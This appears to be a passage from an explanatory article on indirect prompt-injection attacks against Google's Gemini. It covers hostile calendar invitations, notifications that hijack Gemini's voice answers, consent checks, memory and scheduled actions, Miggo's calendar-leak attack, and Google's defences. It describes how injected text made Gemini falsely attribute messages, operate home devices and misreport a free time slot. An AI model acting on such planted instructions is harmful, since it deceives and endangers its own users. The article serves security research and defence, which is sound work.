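The researchers sent Google a detailed report with videos on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy defences, and met them online on 6 March. In June it published its general strategy against prompt injection and thanked all three by name. On 26 June it asked them to include a statement in their paper. They presented the work at Black Hat on 6 August. Google also paid them a bug bounty, according to Witts.

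In its June post, Google said it had trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks and added five more layers of defence around the model. Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files and discard them. Google also adds reminders for the model to keep to the user's task. A filter removes suspicious links, and Gemini asks for confirmation before risky actions such as deleting an event. Users are notified when Google has blocked something. Nassi and colleagues write that these measures were either ineffective or not yet in place at the time of their study.

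Google said in its statement for the paper that it had since strengthened the confirmations, the handling of links and the classifiers, and had rolled out the changes to all users before the talks. It reran the original attacks and many variations and reported, without giving figures, that the defences held, but Yair found a way past them that same summer.

In the statement, Google also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had carried them out on Google's live products and filmed the results. Google may have meant that nobody had used them against a real victim, which would be a fair point, but it didn't say so. The word also conflicts with the longer version of the statement, in which Google thanks the researchers for helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack". The emergency effort that Google describes, with several teams and an aggressive schedule,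 is better evidence of how seriously it took the findings.

### Whether anyone can fix it

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and widely read security writer, recommended the paper on his blog, Schneier on Security, in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (3 September 2025). He called it "really good research" and drew a broader conclusion than the researchers had. He considers prompt injection a fundamental property of current language models, which cannot separate trusted commands from untrusted data. He says the possible attacks are endless and there is "no way to block them as a class", so he thinks a solution will require new basic science.

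Google has since come close to agreeing that there is no permanent fix. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) wrote on behalf of the company's AI security team that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from. The team collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, then generates variations on them to retrain its classifiers and Gemini itself. This should make known kinds of attack steadily harder, but it cannot guarantee protection against new kinds.

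Gavish also describes fixed rules, such as mandatory confirmations and limits on which tools may follow one another. Schneier's argument is weaker against these rules because they don't depend on detecting an attack. If Gemini always needed the user's clear consent to open a window after reading a stranger's text, the wording of that text would not matter. The user would have to answer more questions, and would have to understand each one before answering. Rules about tools also don't help when Gemini's own words cause the harm, as with the false diagnosis or a link to a phishing site.

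Nassi and colleagues expected two further kinds of attack. In the first, an attacker would hide instructions in something public, such as the name of a fake restaurant on Google Maps, where anyone's assistant might come across them. The second would require no action from the victim, because some systems already run a language model on incoming messages automatically. Their example was Apple Intelligence, which summarises a phone's notifications as they arrive.

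## Yair's return to Gemini and his views on AI assistants, 2025 to 2026

Yair's next study also used notifications, but on Android phones, and the victim had to ask for them. He reported the attack to Google on 17 August 2025, eleven days after the Black Hat talk on calendar invitations. Nassi and colleagues gave the calendar talk again that autumn at CODE BLUE, a security conference in Japan. Yair wrote up the Android study alone, and SafeBreach published it on 3 June 2026 as "Gemini's Secret Affair".

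### From the calendar to notifications

An invitation reaches Gemini through one app, and users can restrict who may send them one, but notifications come from many apps. On Android, a Gemini feature called Utilities can read out and reply to notifications from WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram, Messenger and ordinary SMS. Yair called this attack surface (the set of places where an attacker can get in) "effectively infinite", which is a slight exaggeration because the attacker still needs the victim's number or username.

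He was also interested in how people treat messages. Few people would question a manager's routine request to upload a document. Yair expects people to ask Gemini for their notifications by voice mostly when they can't look at their phones, such as while driving. They then have to rely on Gemini to tell them who wrote each message. A voice assistant also asks questions and waits for answers, which gives an attacker several exchanges to work with.

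At first Yair could change what Gemini said but could not make it operate anything. Delayed Tool Invocation, which had opened the windows in the calendar study, now failed every time. He got past the new defence with a class of attacks he named Fake Context Alignment, in which the security check registered consent to something other than what the user believed they had agreed to.

### Old effects and new ones

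Yair says he recovered "almost all" of the effects that people assumed Google had fixed, and he added some that the calendar attack had not produced.

| Effect | Calendar study, 2025 | Notification study, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| False or abusive spoken answers | Shown | Shown |
| Control of windows, boiler and lights | Shown | Shown |
| Finding the victim's location through a website | Shown | Shown |
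| Streaming the victim's video on Zoom | Shown | Shown |
| Deleting events, stealing email subject lines | Shown | Not listed |
| False message attributed to a real contact | Not shown | Shown |
| Lasting change to Gemini's memory | Failed | Shown |
| Recurring scheduled action | Failed | Shown |

The false messages needed no consent, because Gemini only had to speak. In one version, the attacker knew the name of the victim's manager. In another, the attacker knew nobody's name, and Gemini attributed the invented message to a real person whose notification was waiting on the phone. Yair thinks this second version could work against millions of people, because an attacker would not have to research each victim. He did not try it on that scale, and each victim would have to ask Gemini for their notifications.

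For the memory attack, Yair had Gemini permanently save the victim's name as "Danny". SafeBreach presents long-term effects as something its earlier research had not identified. That is slightly overstated, because the 2025 paper had listed memory poisoning, but Yair's own method could now achieve it. Gemini's memory is tied to the user's account, so a false fact planted through a phone could also affect answers on a computer or smart speaker.

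The scheduled action made Gemini read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. This gives an attacker nothing directly, but the danger is presumably that Gemini would also take in any messages the attacker had sent since the last reading, without the user having to ask.

The Zoom attack had to get past another new defence, in which Gemini checked web addresses against Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, before opening them. The check covered only the address Gemini received, not where it led. Aikido had exploited a similar gap between checking a path and using it. For the demonstration, Yair set the test phone to treat his own server as safebreach.com. The film is good evidence of how Gemini behaved, but an attacker would need a real site that Google trusted.

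### How firm the findings are

Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that it had mitigated both the notification attack and the bypass, which is the best evidence that the attack was real. Yair's explanation of the security check is less certain because he inferred it from outside, as The Hacker News (2026) points out.

SafeBreach says that attacks through notifications can work "reliably" but, as in the calendar paper, gives no success rate. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* calls the flaw critical, but the flaw has no CVE and therefore no public severity score to support that description.

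TechRepublic also reports no sign that criminals used the technique. That is only mildly reassuring, because an outside researcher has little chance of seeing such an attack on a stranger's phone. Google's servers handle the requests, so the company is much better placed to look.

The attack worked only on Android, because Gemini cannot read notifications on iPhones or on the web. Android users who don't want to rely on Google's fix can disconnect Utilities in Gemini's settings or withdraw the Google app's permission to read notifications. In *Attacks on Gemini*, the security company Kaspersky also suggests hiding the text of messages in notifications, which leaves Gemini little to read. With each of these measures, the user gives up some of the convenience that made the attack possible.

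### What the user perceives

Yair drew three conclusions for the designers of assistants. The first is that they must "track every channel of communication between the assistant and the user". A phone assistant can speak and display text at the same time. If the user misses part of this output, the system's record of the conversation no longer matches the user's understanding of it, and a "yes" may be recorded as agreement to something the user did not intend.

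The defences that Google announced in June 2025 mostly deal with hostile text and links, and do little to address this problem. The exception is user confirmation. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) illustrates it with a screen in the Gemini app that lists three calendar events and asks whether to delete them. This is a sound safeguard for someone who is reading the screen, but not for someone who is driving.

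This is the best supported of Yair's conclusions, because his attack shows that a recorded "yes" can be worthless. His remedy is harder than it sounds because Google can log every word that Gemini speaks or displays, but not what a driver heard or understood. It might be more practical for the app itself to ask a fixed question before any sensitive action, one that no incoming message could reword or hide.

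In a talk on 4 March 2026 about protecting Gemini in Workspace, Google's set of office products, Nicolas Lidzborski of Google described a problem with asking users more questions. According to ai-era.pages.dev's *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google* (2026), third-party notes on the slides and transcript, he warned that people check requests carefully at first and then "just become approval bots".

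### One model for every instruction

Yair also concludes that the current architecture is flawed. He describes the language model as a "magic box" that receives instructions from both the system behind it and the conversation. He argues that as long as these arrive together, an attacker only has to look legitimate enough.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (which gives no surname), made a more detailed case for this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into something like a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C thinks a language model may never have an equivalent fix, because all it does with any text is predict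 what comes next. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He thanks Rehberger for discussions, so he has some connection to this line of research, but he bases his argument on how language models work rather than on any particular attack on Gemini.

Some of Google's own staff now say much the same. The abstract of Lidzborski's talk, in Thinkst's *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google Speed* (2026), lists the calendar hijack among "real-world attacks", although Google had called the techniques "theoretical" the summer before. According to the notes on the talk, he said that filters and classifiers cannot keep attackers out, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction endlessly and needs only one version to get through. He also said that a second language model acting as a judge can be fooled in the same way.

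Google told Yair that its fix was a better classifier. This is a little surprising, because Gavish says fixed rules are faster to change, since Google can do it through settings without retraining a model. Google may also have changed some rules. If it changed only the classifier, anyone whose message gets past it might still be able to exploit the weakness in the consent check.

Even if a model can always be confused, the system around it can limit the damage. David C recommends that when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's, a principle from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. After reading a stranger's message, Gemini could then do only what the stranger was allowed to do, which would not include opening the windows.

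This would have stopped Yair's attacks on the home, but a driver who heard that a friend was waiting at the gate could not have asked Gemini to open it in the same conversation. Lidzborski proposed a less strict system that records where each piece of data came from and, as the risk rises, restricts the tools or asks for confirmation.

Google already limits privileges in Workspace Studio, a separate product for automating office tasks. Google says each task has its own identity and only the permissions it needs, so a task that sends email cannot open the user's files. Limiting permissions is much easier for a task with one purpose than for an assistant that people expect to do almost anything. Yair is probably right that the model itself will stay exposed. His verdict on the architecture is convincing for systems that rely on judging whether text looks legitimate, but less convincing for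 systems that limit what the model can do after reading it.

### Trust in other people

Yair's third conclusion is that designers concentrate on whether users can trust the AI and forget that users also trust the friends, relatives and managers whose messages it reads. An attacker who controls the assistant's words can exploit that trust. Calendar events offered less scope for this because few people follow instructions in a meeting title.

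Limits on tools don't help when the harm comes from Gemini's own words. That leaves only the classifiers and the model's training, which both depend on recognising an attack. The problem in Yair's third conclusion would therefore remain even if Google adopted every restriction David C recommends.

It is harder to judge how much harm the attack would do. Yair thinks a victim is "highly likely to comply", but SafeBreach reports no trial with users. Criminals already pretend to be people's bosses in ordinary text messages. An attack through Gemini would add a real contact's name, spoken by an assistant the victim uses every day, and would remove the unfamiliar number that might have exposed the fraud. One remedy would be for the phone's ordinary software, rather than the model, to announce the sender and read the message word for word. Users would lose the summaries, but an injected instruction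 could no longer change the sender or the message they hear.

### Whether fixes last

Google had tested its new defences before the August 2025 talks, and the defences may well have worked against everything it had tried. But Yair's bypass changed both the entry point and the way of obtaining consent.

Miggo, an application security company, found another way to attack Gemini through the calendar. Its researchers hid instructions in an event's description and sent the invitation to a test user. When the user asked whether a certain day was free, Gemini wrote a summary of that day's meetings, including private ones, into a new event. It then replied that the time was free. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could have read the new event.

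Google already had a separate language model checking for malicious prompts, but Miggo's instructions got past it because, according to Miggo, each step resembled something a user might reasonably request. The attack also avoided several of Google's other defences. Gemini did not have to open a web address or call on an unrelated agent, because the stolen information never left the calendar. Google's example of an action that needed confirmation was deleting an event, whereas this attack created a seemingly harmless event with the stolen information in its description.

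SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Miggo's finding on 19 January 2026, two months after Google confirmed its fix for Yair's attack, but the researchers probably ran their test before that fix, in the summer of 2025. Their test instructions mention Saturday 19 July, which fits that year. Google was still introducing its classifiers that June. The result is good evidence that the filter of that period missed plausible requests, but it does not show whether the improved November version would also miss them. Google also confirmed and mitigated the flaw that Miggo found.

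After Yair's study appeared, Kaspersky accepted that Google had fixed both of SafeBreach's attacks but said it expected people to find new ways around the defences. Gavish says Google tests each new defence by running simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other apps with and without it, and that training has reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini. He gives no figures, so nobody outside Google can tell how many attempts an attacker now needs.
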